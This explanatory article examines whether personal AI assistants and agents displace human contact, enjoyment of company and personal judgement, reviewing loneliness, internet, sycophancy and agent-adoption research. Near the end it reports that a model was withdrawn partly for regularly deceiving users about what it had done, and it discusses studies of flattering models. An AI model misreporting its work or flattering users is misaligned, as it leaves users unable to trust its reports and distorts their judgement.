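# Personal AI assistants and the concern that they replace human activities and relationships

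## What personal AI assistants are and what people fear they replace

A personal AI assistant is a general-purpose AI product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that an individual uses for everyday questions, tasks, advice or conversation. In one evening, someone might ask one for a recipe that uses up half a cabbage, a reply to a difficult message from a landlord, and advice about a quarrel with a sister. Each answer arrives in seconds, and most are good enough. Twenty years ago, the recipe might have come from a mother over the phone, the wording from a tactful friend, and the advice from a brother who had watched the two of them fight since childhood. Or the person might have found the recipe in a cookbook and had no help with the message or the quarrel.

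Critics worry that people who turn to an assistant for help may not call the relatives and friends they used to ask, and may get less practice at working things out alone. Displacement is a fall in contact with people, or in doing and deciding things oneself, that comes from using an assistant. It can happen even to people who don't talk to a chatbot for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks, and some described asking relatives for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues instead.

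### Assistants and companion apps

Most assistants run on a large language model, which a developer trains on enormous quantities of text until it can reply fluently to almost any request. The developer then trains it further to be helpful and connects it to tools such as web search. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an assistant as an artificial agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, then plans and carries out sequences of actions on the user's behalf. In 2024 that was mostly a forecast, since the assistants people had mainly answered questions, but by December 2026 it fit what companies were selling.

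That definition does not include company or comfort, which are central to companion apps. These products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are designed mainly for ongoing social or role-play conversation with an AI character. People return to a companion app to talk to someone, or something like a person, while they usually use a general assistant to get a task done.

Some people confide in ChatGPT, and Replika users can ask practical questions, so it helps to sort uses as well as products. Instrumental use means getting something done or finding something out, while affective use means seeking emotional support, personal talk or companionship. Asking about the quarrel with the sister may be both, because the user wants an answer and may also want someone to take their side.

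Several features of general assistants are relevant to the concern that they replace other people. The most obvious is that they are always available, while a brother may be asleep, busy or tired of hearing about a problem. Zhao and colleagues add that asking an assistant for help spares the user the social discomfort of asking a person, which might mean owing a favour or looking foolish. Assistants with memory also store details from earlier chats and use them later, so the user does not have to explain the family history again, which used to be an advantage of talking to old friends.

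Voice makes the exchange feel more like a conversation. ChatGPT's newer voice models can be interrupted and make the small noises of a person listening. About 250 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a second-hand summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. That figure includes plain dictation, so fewer people are holding spoken conversations.

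Most recently, assistants have gained the ability to act in other programs. OpenAI launched assistants called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers in December. Dots, which compete with Meta's Muse, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through any accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They also keep working on standing assignments after the user closes the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

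OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes one everyday use as spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helping to rearrange the shifts. Somebody used to do that by phoning the volunteers. Few people would have called those conversations socialising, but an assistant can remove them without anyone having chosen to see less of other people.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September. A month later Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up 350 million in a year (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Weekly and monthly counts are not comparable, and many people must be included in both. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about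 half used chatbots and roughly a quarter of all adults used them at least daily. ChatGPT alone reached 44%, while Character.ai was among the products that about a tenth or fewer used. Even if a companion app affects its average user more strongly, a general assistant can matter more in total because so many more people use one.

People also use assistants more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The number of kinds of task a person has tried can only go up, so the growth in messages is better evidence that assistants become part of more of people's day.

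### Less time, less satisfaction, less judgement

People who fear displacement often treat three separate worries as one, but a study relevant to one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

One worry is that people who use assistants will spend less time with other people, or see fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. The assistant can replace the person someone would have asked, as with the mother and the recipe, or it can take over work that would have brought people together, as with the volunteers' shifts. They also describe a possible opposite effect, in which an assistant finishes chores sooner and its user has more time for friends. Reasoning alone cannot settle which effect is larger, but researchers can measure how many hours users spend with others and how many people they see.

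Another worry is that people might see their friends as much as before but enjoy it less. An assistant is patient at any hour, has no bad days of its own to talk about, and is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's views or actions more than is warranted. A friend who interrupts, forgets, and disagrees may start to seem like hard work by comparison. Counting hours spent together wouldn't detect this, so researchers have to ask people how their conversations with others felt, preferably more than once.

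People also fear that assistants replace the user's own judgement. Someone who often asks an assistant what to do in their own life, which is called seeking personal guidance, might lose the ability to decide for themselves, or make worse decisions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists limits on the user's personal development among the risks of relationships with assistants, along with the exploitation of emotional dependence (distress at losing access to the assistant, or a felt need for it in order to cope). The worry about judgement applies even to people who would never have consulted a friend. But someone who asks a brother for advice isn't deciding alone either, so the worry is justified only if an assistant's advice differs from a brother's in some way that matters, perhaps because it is flattering, or because it is so easy to get that people stop trying to decide for themselves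 first.

A personal AI assistant can replace some of a person's activities without replacing their relationships. For example, a man might let an assistant settle every small dilemma and spend the hour this saves with friends at the pub. He would have more company than before but less practice at making decisions. Evidence that his social life is thriving would not address concerns about his judgement.

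### How to read the studies

Whether an assistant replaces a human activity or relationship depends on whether the person would otherwise have asked a friend, paid a professional, searched the web or done nothing. If they would have used a recipe website, the assistant replaced the website, and they had stopped calling their mother for recipes years earlier. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that older technologies also let people manage without one another, but they think the breadth of things a single product can take over is new. Americans in the Pew survey most commonly answered that chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships, though it is hard for people to notice the calls they would have made without a chatbot.

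Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of assistants are lonelier than light users. This correlation has at least three possible explanations. The assistant may make people lonely, lonely people may turn to assistants, or something else, such as a move to a new city, may cause both the loneliness and the use. Following the same people for months helps because it shows which change came first, but people who take up a habit still differ from people who don't in ways that no questionnaire fully captures.

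Random assignment deals with this problem. Researchers let chance decide who gets which treatment, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment is the likely cause. Experiments that give people a chatbot are informative about new users, but less so about someone who has relied on ChatGPT for two years. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead randomly assign existing users to give up a technology for a time. Zhao and colleagues did this with 625 ChatGPT users, assigning some to abstain for two weeks and the others for one day. Everyone in the trial had been willing to go without AI for $40 a week, so the participants may not be typical of people who would have refused the money, even though random assignment made the two groups comparable with each other.

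Loneliness is the outcome that comes up most often in this research, where it has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. *Measuring loneliness* (2018), guidance from Britain's Office for National Statistics, defines it as an unwelcome feeling that arises when people's relationships fall short of those they want. Social isolation refers to how often someone is alone, so a person can be isolated and content, or feel lonely in company.

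Some people, perhaps especially older men, are reluctant to admit to loneliness, so researchers often avoid the word. The short questionnaire that ONS recommends asks how often people feel that they lack companionship, feel left out, and feel isolated from others. Researchers score each answer 1 for "hardly ever or never", 2 for "some of the time" or 3 for "often", then add the scores to get a total from 3 to 9, as described in *Three-Item Loneliness Scale (TILS)*, a guide from the Czech university institute OUSHI. ONS also recommends asking directly, "How often do you feel lonely?", but only after the other questions, so that it does not influence their answers. These questions are for surveys and are no use for diagnosing an individual.

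The longer instrument is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, whose widely used revised version has 20 statements that people rate from 1 ("never") to 4 ("often"). Researchers often treat the short questionnaire as a shorter version of the same test, but Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues argue in *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales* that this is a mistake. The 20 statements mix the feeling of loneliness with judgements about one's social circle, such as whether there are people to turn to, while the three short questions cover only the feeling. This matters for displacement because someone who stops calling friends might report having fewer people to turn to, and so score as lonelier on the long scale, without feeling any worse.

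Even the short version varies. Carnegie Mellon University lists one with four possible answers per question instead of three, so its totals run from 3 to 12, and a one-point change on it is not the same as a one-point change on the British version. Researchers therefore report standardized effects, which express a difference in standard deviations of the outcome. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

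Adult men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so a difference of 0.1 standard deviations is 7 millimetres, which nobody would notice across a room, and a difference of 0.5 is 3.5 centimetres, which people might. For loneliness, if scores on the 3-to-9 questionnaire have a standard deviation of 2 points, an improvement of 0.1 is equivalent to one person in five moving a single answer down one step, from "often" to "some of the time", while the other four stay the same. An improvement of 0.5 would need all five to move an answer down one step. The effects can also be compared by picking one person at random from the treated group and one from the comparison group. The treated person would be the less lonely of the two 50 times in 100 if the treatment had no effect, about 53 times with an effect of 0.1, and about 64 times with an effect of 0.5.

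In the deactivation experiment, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). If the longer break had made no difference, a gap at least this big would still occur by chance about three times in a hundred. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect, which is small for the average participant. Nearly everybody could have felt very slightly less lonely, or one person in ten could have improved by a whole standard deviation while the rest stayed the same. It is impossible to tell which from the average alone.

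## The arguments that assistants displace people, and the replies

Critics offer several explanations for how an assistant that suggests recipes could make someone lonelier, since measuring a difference in loneliness does not explain how it came about. Each explanation rests on assumptions that could be true of some users but not others. Most are also older than assistants, as researchers had much the same argument about the internet twenty-five years ago.

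### Time spent with the machine

A day has 24 hours, so time spent with an assistant has to come from something else. If it comes from time with friends and family, heavier users will see less of them. But it could instead come from television, sleep, or a slower way of doing the same task.

Norman Nie, a Stanford political scientist, and his doctoral student Sunshine Hillygus made this argument about the internet. Stanford's business school reported their finding that people who used the internet more at home spent much less time with friends and family, while use at work had no such effect (Stanford GSB, 2002). *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* (Nie, Hillygus and Erbring, 2008) describes this as a "hydraulic" theory, in which time online pushes out time face to face. The evidence came from time diaries, in which people record what they did over a day. The diaries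 also showed that people who used the internet at work spent less time with colleagues.

Estimates of the size of the loss vary widely. Nie's institute surveyed 4,839 Americans in June 2004, according to ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time*. The New York Times' *Internet Use Said to Cut Into TV Viewing and Socializing* reports that each hour online was associated with 23.5 fewer minutes of face-to-face contact. The economist Scott Wallsten's figure is far smaller. By the per-minute rates that Nieman Lab quotes from his work, each hour of online leisure was associated with 3 fewer minutes of offline socialising, 16 fewer minutes of work and 7 fewer minutes of sleep. Part of the gap must come from definitions, since Nie counted contact with co-workers and family as well as friends, and Wallsten looked only at leisure.

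Both figures are correlations, and could arise because people spend more time online when their friends are away. Following the same people over time gives better evidence of cause. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, also an author of the 2026 deactivation experiment, and his colleagues gave Pittsburgh families a computer and internet access. *Internet paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 households during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with family at home, their social circles shrank, and they grew lonelier and more depressed. Kraut's team called this a paradox because people were using the internet heavily to communicate, which usually does them good.

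Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) later returned to the same families in *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, adding a survey from February 1998, and found that most of the harm had faded. Loneliness no longer rose with internet use after the first 12 to 18 months, and depressive symptoms, which had risen with use at first, now fell with it. Only the link between internet use and stress lasted. The team published the revision in a journal in 2002 as *Internet Paradox Revisited*.

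They also recruited people who had just bought a computer or a television, and tried to run an experiment. Half of the households with new computers got free internet service, and the other half got $225. Within six months, 84% of the households that got the money were online anyway, so the researchers had to compare heavier internet users with lighter ones instead. Over the year, heavier users' social circles grew more, and so did their face-to-face contact with friends and family, though only slightly. Television was the only home activity that people spent less time on overall.

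Kiesler and colleagues suspect that the internet changed more than the people did. Few of the Pittsburgh families' friends and relatives were online in 1995, but many more were by 1998.

Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, turned the disagreement into two competing hypotheses they could test. Under the displacement hypothesis, talking online reduces the time teenagers spend with existing friends, which weakens those friendships and makes the teenagers less happy. Under the stimulation hypothesis, talking online leads friends to spend more time together, which improves their friendships and makes them happier.

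Valkenburg and Peter surveyed 1,210 Dutch teenagers in December 2005. Those who spent more time on instant messaging also met their friends somewhat more often, which favoured the hypothesis that messaging stimulates contact with friends. Time in public chatrooms had no such link. The difference probably arose because 91% of respondents often or always used messaging to talk to existing friends, while only 37% used chatrooms that way. However, this was a single survey, and they acknowledge that sociable teenagers may simply have messaged more.

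The internet seems to have become better for people's social lives as their friends joined it, and messaging went with more time together because it connected people to their friends. A conversation with an assistant involves no other person, so the worries about assistants may not fade as the earlier ones did. For stimulation to happen, an assistant would have to bring people together, for instance by finding an evening when five friends are all free for dinner.

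The time assistants save is a better reply to the displacement argument than the reply from history. An hour of television saves no time, but someone who uses an assistant to write a letter in two minutes instead of forty has 38 minutes left, which they can spend with people. Whether using an assistant for tasks displaces people therefore depends on what users do with the saved time. This reply does not apply to someone who talks to an assistant for company for an hour every evening, because that hour saves no time.

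### Help no longer asked for

An assistant can save time by making it unnecessary to ask another person. The argument that this displaces people has three premises: people used to get a lot of everyday help from one another, they turn to whichever source of help is easiest, and the short conversations involved did them some good apart from the answer. If all three are true, people who get an assistant will lose such conversations without deciding to give them up.

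A close test of the last two premises involved smartphones. Kushlev, Proulx and Dunn (2017), in *Digitally connected, socially disconnected*, sent students at the University of British Columbia to find an unfamiliar building and randomly chose who could take a phone. They ran the experiment twice, with 92 students and then with 182. In the second run, students took about 12 minutes with a phone and about 16 without, and 12% of the phoneless group never found the building. The phoneless students talked to 2.3 people on average, compared with 0.3 for those with phones. More than 80% of the phone group spoke to nobody.

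Across both runs, the students with phones felt 0.43 standard deviations less connected to other people. They were also in a slightly better mood (0.25), because the task had been easier. Kushlev and colleagues calculate that the loss of connection cancelled part of the improvement in mood. They also described the task to 102 other people and asked them to predict how connected they would feel. Having a phone made no difference to these predictions, so the students were probably not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

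Even brief exchanges, such as those with a barista, may matter to people's well-being. Sandstrom and Dunn (2014), in *Is Efficiency Overrated?*, asked some customers to smile at the barista, make eye contact and have a brief chat, and others to be as efficient as possible. The customers who chatted left in a better mood, apparently because they felt a greater sense of belonging. The groups had only 29 and 31 people, according to Sandstrom's slides in Campaign to End Loneliness' *Talking to Strangers*, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

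One reason people give up these exchanges, even if they are pleasant, is that they expect them to go badly. Kushlev and colleagues describe an experiment on Chicago public transport in which commuters guessed that fewer than half of their fellow passengers would be willing to talk. When the researchers told people to try it, none reported being snubbed. Other research found that people underestimate how willing strangers are to help. The risk of rejection that people avoid by using an assistant is therefore smaller than they think.

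The argument about assistants is that small requests, such as asking your mother for a recipe, keep relationships going for years. The experiments don't quite test this, because they measured how people felt minutes after talking to a stranger. The argument is plausible, since a recipe is a good excuse to ring someone. But a daughter who likes talking to her mother can find another excuse, and one who only ever rang for recipes may not have been getting much from the calls.

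The strongest objection is that many people have nobody to ask. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer does not lose a conversation with a lawyer by asking ChatGPT about her deposit. Kushlev and colleagues do not expect their results to hold where other people are unavailable or unwilling to help, and their study took place on a university campus in the daytime, where many people could give directions. Asking is also physically or socially difficult for some users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about risks, notes that even simple voice assistants can help autistic adolescents and people with limited mobility or multiple sclerosis.

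For these users the first premise is false, and an assistant is a clear gain in the short run. The long-run effect is harder to judge, because asking for help is also how people get to know others they can ask later. A man who has just moved to a new town can meet his neighbour by borrowing a ladder. If an assistant explains how to manage without the ladder, he may still have nobody to ask the following year.

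### A worked example

Someone with the right numbers could calculate whether saved time makes up for lost requests. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Net weekly change in human contact = (time saved × share of it spent with people) − (requests × share that would have gone to a person × minutes each)

The same use of an assistant can increase one person's contact with others and reduce another's, depending on how they spend the time it saves. Suppose an assistant saves someone 120 minutes a week, after subtracting the time spent using it, and she spends 15% of that with other people. She gains 18 minutes of company. Suppose also that 10% of her 40 weekly requests would otherwise have gone to a person, for six minutes each. She loses 24 minutes that way, so she ends up with 6 minutes less human contact than before. If she spent 25% of the saved time with people, she would gain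 30 minutes and end up with 6 minutes more. She would break even at 20%.

Researchers have measured some of these terms, or something similar. The old internet studies give a rough idea of how much saved time might go to people, if it returned to them at the rate at which internet use seemed to take it away. At Wallsten's rate of 5%, she would be 18 minutes worse off, and at Nie's rate of 39%, she would be about 23 minutes better off. The most pessimistic estimate about the internet therefore gives the most favorable result for assistants, though neither man was studying what people do with time they save.

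It is unclear how much time assistants save. When Zhao and colleagues blocked access to assistants for two weeks, they detected no change in how long people worked. If assistants saved a lot of time at work, we would expect people to work longer without them, unless they left tasks undone.

The share of requests that would have gone to a person is the hardest term to measure because it is a counterfactual. In the same trial, 7.7% of the written answers about social life mentioned turning to people for help or company that the participant would otherwise have sought from AI. This figure doesn't measure how many requests went to people instead, since a participant who gave such an answer might have asked a colleague one question in a fortnight, or twenty.

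The six-minute average can be misleading. Nine calls to a mother about recipes might take two minutes each, and the tenth might take 42 because the conversation turned to an aunt's operation. An assistant that answers all ten recipe questions removes the long call along with the short ones, and nobody can tell in advance which call would have been the long one.

Counting minutes also doesn't measure how much the contact is worth. The phoneless students in Kushlev's experiment can't have spent long in conversation, since the walk alone took 10 to 12 of their 16 minutes, yet they felt considerably more connected than the students with phones. An extra half hour beside a silent spouse might do less to make someone feel connected. The formula also covers only the user. When she stops calling her mother for recipes, her mother loses the calls too, and her mother may not have an assistant that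 saves her time.

### Understanding without effort

The worry that people will enjoy their friends less depends on the assumption that they judge company partly by what else is available. If they get used to winning an assistant's approval with almost no effort, they may find it tiring to listen to a friend talk about her week, and do less to maintain the friendship.

Sherry Turkle of MIT, who has studied people's relationships with computers for four decades, argues that people who spend more and more time with imitations of warmth and empathy are preparing themselves to forget what the real thing feels like. *Are AI chatbots making us less human?*, by Kane, DelViscio and colleagues, discusses her argument.

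This is a loss only if the laborious parts of friendship are worth having. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends them in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* about how flattering AI distorts social judgement and behaviour. Part of the difficulty is that flattery is pleasant. Perry told Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that a chatbot's subtle compliments feel good and mount up the longer someone works with it. Myra Cheng, who ran experiments on the subject, worries that AI makes it very easy to avoid friction with other people, when some of it is productive (reported by Stanford University, 2026). For example, two sisters arguing about who was rude at a wedding do not enjoy it, but each finds out what the other minds. If one of them consults an assistant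 instead, it hears only her account.

Some experimental evidence supports the concern that assistants displace people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people who used a flattering model for three weeks were less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral model, though they spent as much time with others. Both results are about flattery, which developers can reduce, and they are much weaker evidence against an assistant that tells users when they have behaved badly.

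Some people found company hard work long before they had an assistant. A shy woman who dreads ringing her landlord could rehearse the call with an assistant, find that she knows what to say, and then ring him. Even *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* acknowledges that AI companions might improve people's relationships with other humans.

Early internet researchers tested a version of this hope. Their social compensation hypothesis was that introverts and people with little support would gain most from going online. The rival "rich get richer" hypothesis was that sociable people would use the internet to become more sociable. Kiesler and colleagues found support for the rival hypothesis, since extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who used it more became lonelier.

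That may not carry over to assistants, because strangers on the internet of 1998 could ignore a shy person, while an assistant always answers. This also makes it doubtful as practice, since it does not get bored, take offence or hang up unless the user tells it to play someone who does. Rehearsal is a convincing reply to the critics if the woman goes on to make the phone call. If she rehearses every week and never calls, the assistant has replaced the conversation, as the critics feared.

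### Judgement without practice

Another worry is that assistants weaken judgement, because people learn to make decisions by making them and living with the results, and skills tend to get worse without use. Someone who asks an assistant what to say to her boss, whether to take a flat and how to answer her brother may get good answers but become less able to handle such questions alone.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats this as a problem of dependence and autonomy. *The Code That Binds Us*, a companion paper by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, explains autonomy roughly as acting on one's own motives, without undue outside pressure. A lot of delegation is harmless by that definition. A user who wants a cheap restaurant near the theatre has her own reasons for wanting it, and the assistant only has to find one. If she asks whether to leave her husband, the assistant may also supply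 her reasons for the decision.

Manzini and colleagues also distinguish benefit, the direct good that a relationship does someone, from flourishing, which is about whether it helps them grow into the kind of person they want to be. An assistant could benefit someone greatly and still be bad for their flourishing. For example, if a father has an assistant write all his messages to his teenage daughter, every message might be kinder than the one he would have sent, but after two years he might still have no idea how to talk to her.

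The distinction is also useful for thinking about sycophancy. A user has little chance of noticing bad motives that nobody questions. An assistant that agrees with everything leaves those motives unquestioned, though it can look like a model of respect for autonomy because it hardly seems to impose foreign motives on anyone.

The obvious reply is that people have always delegated decisions. They have asked priests whom to marry, let doctors choose their treatment, and left the household finances to the spouse more willing to manage them. Many people would now struggle to cross an unfamiliar town without a navigation app, as Manzini and colleagues point out, and hardly anyone thinks worse of them for it. Delegating small decisions leaves more attention for large ones, and choosing what to delegate also takes judgement.

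This reply is right about delegation in general, but it doesn't account for how many parts of life a single assistant can cover. A doctor who decides how to treat a patient's knee doesn't advise her on her marriage or job, so the patient still makes those decisions herself. An assistant will advise her on all three. Manzini and colleagues expect people to depend more deeply on assistants than on earlier tools because of this breadth, and because assistants can increasingly act as well as advise. They add that the failure of one product could then disrupt much of a person's life at once. A price change could also end someone's access to an assistant's advice, but not to a friend's. Google DeepMind (2024), which employed many of the researchers, says in its summary of the larger report that relationships with assistants must not rely on emotional or material dependence.

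People also tend to know when they are handing a decision to a doctor. Manzini and colleagues borrow the medical standard that consent is valid only if the person is capable of giving it, gives it freely, and knows the relevant facts. A patient can meet that standard before an operation, but it is harder to apply to someone who began by asking an assistant about recipes and three years later asks it about everything, because she never agreed to that at any particular point.

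Whether judgement fades is an empirical question that philosophy can't settle, and the answer probably depends on the skill. Someone who can no longer read a map needs that skill only when their phone isn't working. Judgement about other people is harder to do without because people often need it on the spot, as when the quarrel with the sister starts again in person and there is no time to ask an assistant what to say.

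## What companies promise and what people hand over

Assistants can displace people only to the extent that they can do what people do and users let them. Companies have promised that assistants will be able to do a lot. In November 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates predicted that software would change completely within five years. He wrote in a blog post that Fortune (2023) reported on that soon "anyone who's online will be able to have a personal assistant" far beyond the technology of the day. Gates called these assistants agents, a word for AI systems that carry out tasks in other programs as well as answering questions. His examples included sending flowers and arranging to meet an old roommate.

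If agents mostly did things like arranging that meeting, they would bring people together. Gates also expected users to keep some control. In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, he describes agents that make suggestions before anyone asks, but the user makes the final decisions.

### Promises of help and promises of company

Companies still talk about assistants mostly as a way to get things done. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product, told the Financial Times that the company wants to build an agent capable of "helping you across everything in your life", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*. In December 2026 OpenAI promised that its Dots would "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might catch an unexpected rise in the internet bill, watch for flats to rent, or notice that a television the user bought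 a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves. Few people ever asked friends to track prices this way, so much of this help replaces a chore or something no one was doing before.

Other companies have made similar promises. When Amazon introduced Alexa+ in February 2025, it gave the example of the assistant finding someone online to repair a broken oven and arranging the visit. In May 2025, Google said it wanted Gemini to be personal and proactive. Apple demonstrated a version of Siri in June 2024 that could work out when a user's mother's flight would land, but postponed it in March 2025. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a third of US adults have a smart speaker such as an Amazon Echo, so voice assistants may reach some people who never open a chatbot.

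Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has also promised companionship. In April 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends but wants "something like 15 friends or something". He expected AI to become compelling for social purposes as it learned more about its users. In an onstage interview in May, quoted by Fortune (2025), he predicted that people would want "a system that knows them well".

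Zuckerberg's friendship figure is too low. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* traces it to a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, and notes that other surveys differ. That survey found that 49% of Americans had three or fewer close friends, so about half had more. MarketBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg Envisions a Future Where Your Friends Are AI Chatbots* suggests the source was instead a 2023 Pew survey, in which 8% of adults had no close friends, 53% had between one and four, and 38% had five or more. Both surveys asked about close friends, a stricter category than people someone would "consider friends", Zuckerberg's phrase. He gave no source for the figure of 15.

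Even correct numbers would not prove that people need AI friends. Zuckerberg told Patel that people reach a point where they are too busy for more friends, and an AI friend takes time too. He thought AI would "probably not" replace in-person contact, which he considers better when people can have it. His argument was about people who can't have it or have less than they want.

Zuckerberg also argued that when users find something valuable and a designer thinks it is bad for them, the users are usually right. Patel doubted that everyone on TikTok would say they were happy with the time they spent there. The disagreement matters a lot for companion products because, if Zuckerberg is wrong, heavy use might be evidence of a bad habit rather than of value.

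Zuckerberg's example of how people already used Meta AI is more reassuring than the talk of friends. They asked it for help with hard conversations they needed to have with a girlfriend or a boss, much as the shy woman might rehearse her call to the landlord.

Products do not always fit neatly on one side. Dots are for tasks, but they are colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name (Keverenge, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, 2026). Meta's task agent, Muse, is free, and Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). A company paid that way has less reason to keep users chatting than one that sells advertising, but it still gains when someone who needs a ladder buys one instead of borrowing a neighbour's.

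### What agents can finish

Shopping has developed more slowly than the announcements implied. In July 2025, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that users could ask ChatGPT to "plan and buy ingredients to make Japanese breakfast for four". That autumn the company launched Instant Checkout but soon moved away from it, and by March 2026 it was offering a redesigned way to find and compare products instead, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI tried payments again that November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details, at first only for US Pro subscribers. The user has to approve every purchase and pass a security check.

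So an agent with a Wallet cannot shop unaided, by design. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), ChatGPT's earlier agent also stopped for approval before sensitive steps, but Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, carried on by itself once the user had started it. The index's researchers looked for independent tests or benchmark results for Comet and found none.

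Approval prevents some expensive mistakes, but it preserves less of the user's judgement than it may seem to. If an agent looks through sixty flats and presents three, the user chooses among those and never learns what was wrong with the other fifty-seven. That may matter when choosing a flat, but it is very unlikely to matter when choosing a phone charger.

The best-known tests of browser agents are rather old. WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, dates from 2024, and the agent its creators built completed about 59% of them. A later system called Browser Use reported 89.1% on 586 of the tasks. If each task had the same independent chance of success, that system would complete ten out of ten only about a third of the time (0.891¹⁰ ≈ 0.32). Agents have improved since then, but people also give them longer jobs. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), which reports both scores, warns that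 such benchmarks reveal little about long tasks or reliability in everyday use.

Short running time was a weakness of AI agents in 2025. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that tasks tended to stop after a few minutes when the outlet tested the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. OpenAI responded in July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, which it said could work on a project for hours.

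By September, a reviewer could hand over a good part of a working day to a Dot. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, named his Kicker. It turned down a radio appearance that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped with an insurance broker's form by finding the lease and checking city websites and budget documents. Newton was impressed, but *OpenAI Unveils Dots* describes his testing as limited, and one journalist's good week doesn't show how often Dots fail.

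Each of those jobs involved another person. The bookkeeper got her answers from Kicker rather than Newton, and if she used an agent too, the two agents might settle the accounts without either person noticing. These were work contacts, and Newton may not miss them. But an agent could use the same abilities to reply to family, such as a sister asking about Christmas.

Users also need to know whether an agent has done what they asked. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better behaved. A friend who forgets to book a restaurant will usually admit it by the time everyone arrives. If an agent misreports its work, the user has to check it, which takes up the time that delegating was supposed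 to save.

### How many people let assistants act

Most people who use ChatGPT cannot have a Dot yet, because Dots come only with paid plans. ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September 2026, according to Inquisitr, compared with 1.2 billion people using it each week. At most, then, about one user in twelve can have a Dot, and many subscribers will not have tried one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said to expect a mass-market version "for billions of people someday".

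Even without agents, people can ask a chatbot to explain something or to produce something. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people were more than twice as likely at work as outside it to have ChatGPT produce an output or perform a task. Outside work, asking for information or clarification was still the largest category. The paper counts drafting a letter that the user then sends as "doing", so its figures overstate how often people let ChatGPT act for them.

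The most detailed figures on personal use of agents come from Comet. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified every agent request that a random sample of 100,000 agent users made on desktop computers between July and October 2025. They judged 55% of the requests to be personal, 30% professional and 16% educational. Most of the researchers worked at Perplexity.

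People mostly asked the agent to look things up. The table compares how often each kind of request involved searching with how often it involved booking, buying or sending. One request could involve both.

| Kind of request | Involved searching | Involved booking, buying or sending | The latter as a share of all agent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights and transport | 93.4% | 9.5% | 0.26% |
| Lodging | 92.9% | 5.5% | 0.10% |
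| Restaurants | 73.8% | 25.0% | 0.09% |
| Services | 54.5% | 20.2% | 0.21% |
| Email | 49.1% | 9.6% | 0.55% |
| Social media and messaging | 49.5% | 20.7% | 1.39% |

Another 1.12% of requests involved sending messages or connection requests on professional networks such as LinkedIn. Together with the emails and social messages, that makes only about 3% of requests that asked the agent to send something to another person. Creating or editing calendar events accounted for 0.64%. These figures count all requests, whether or not the agent completed them.

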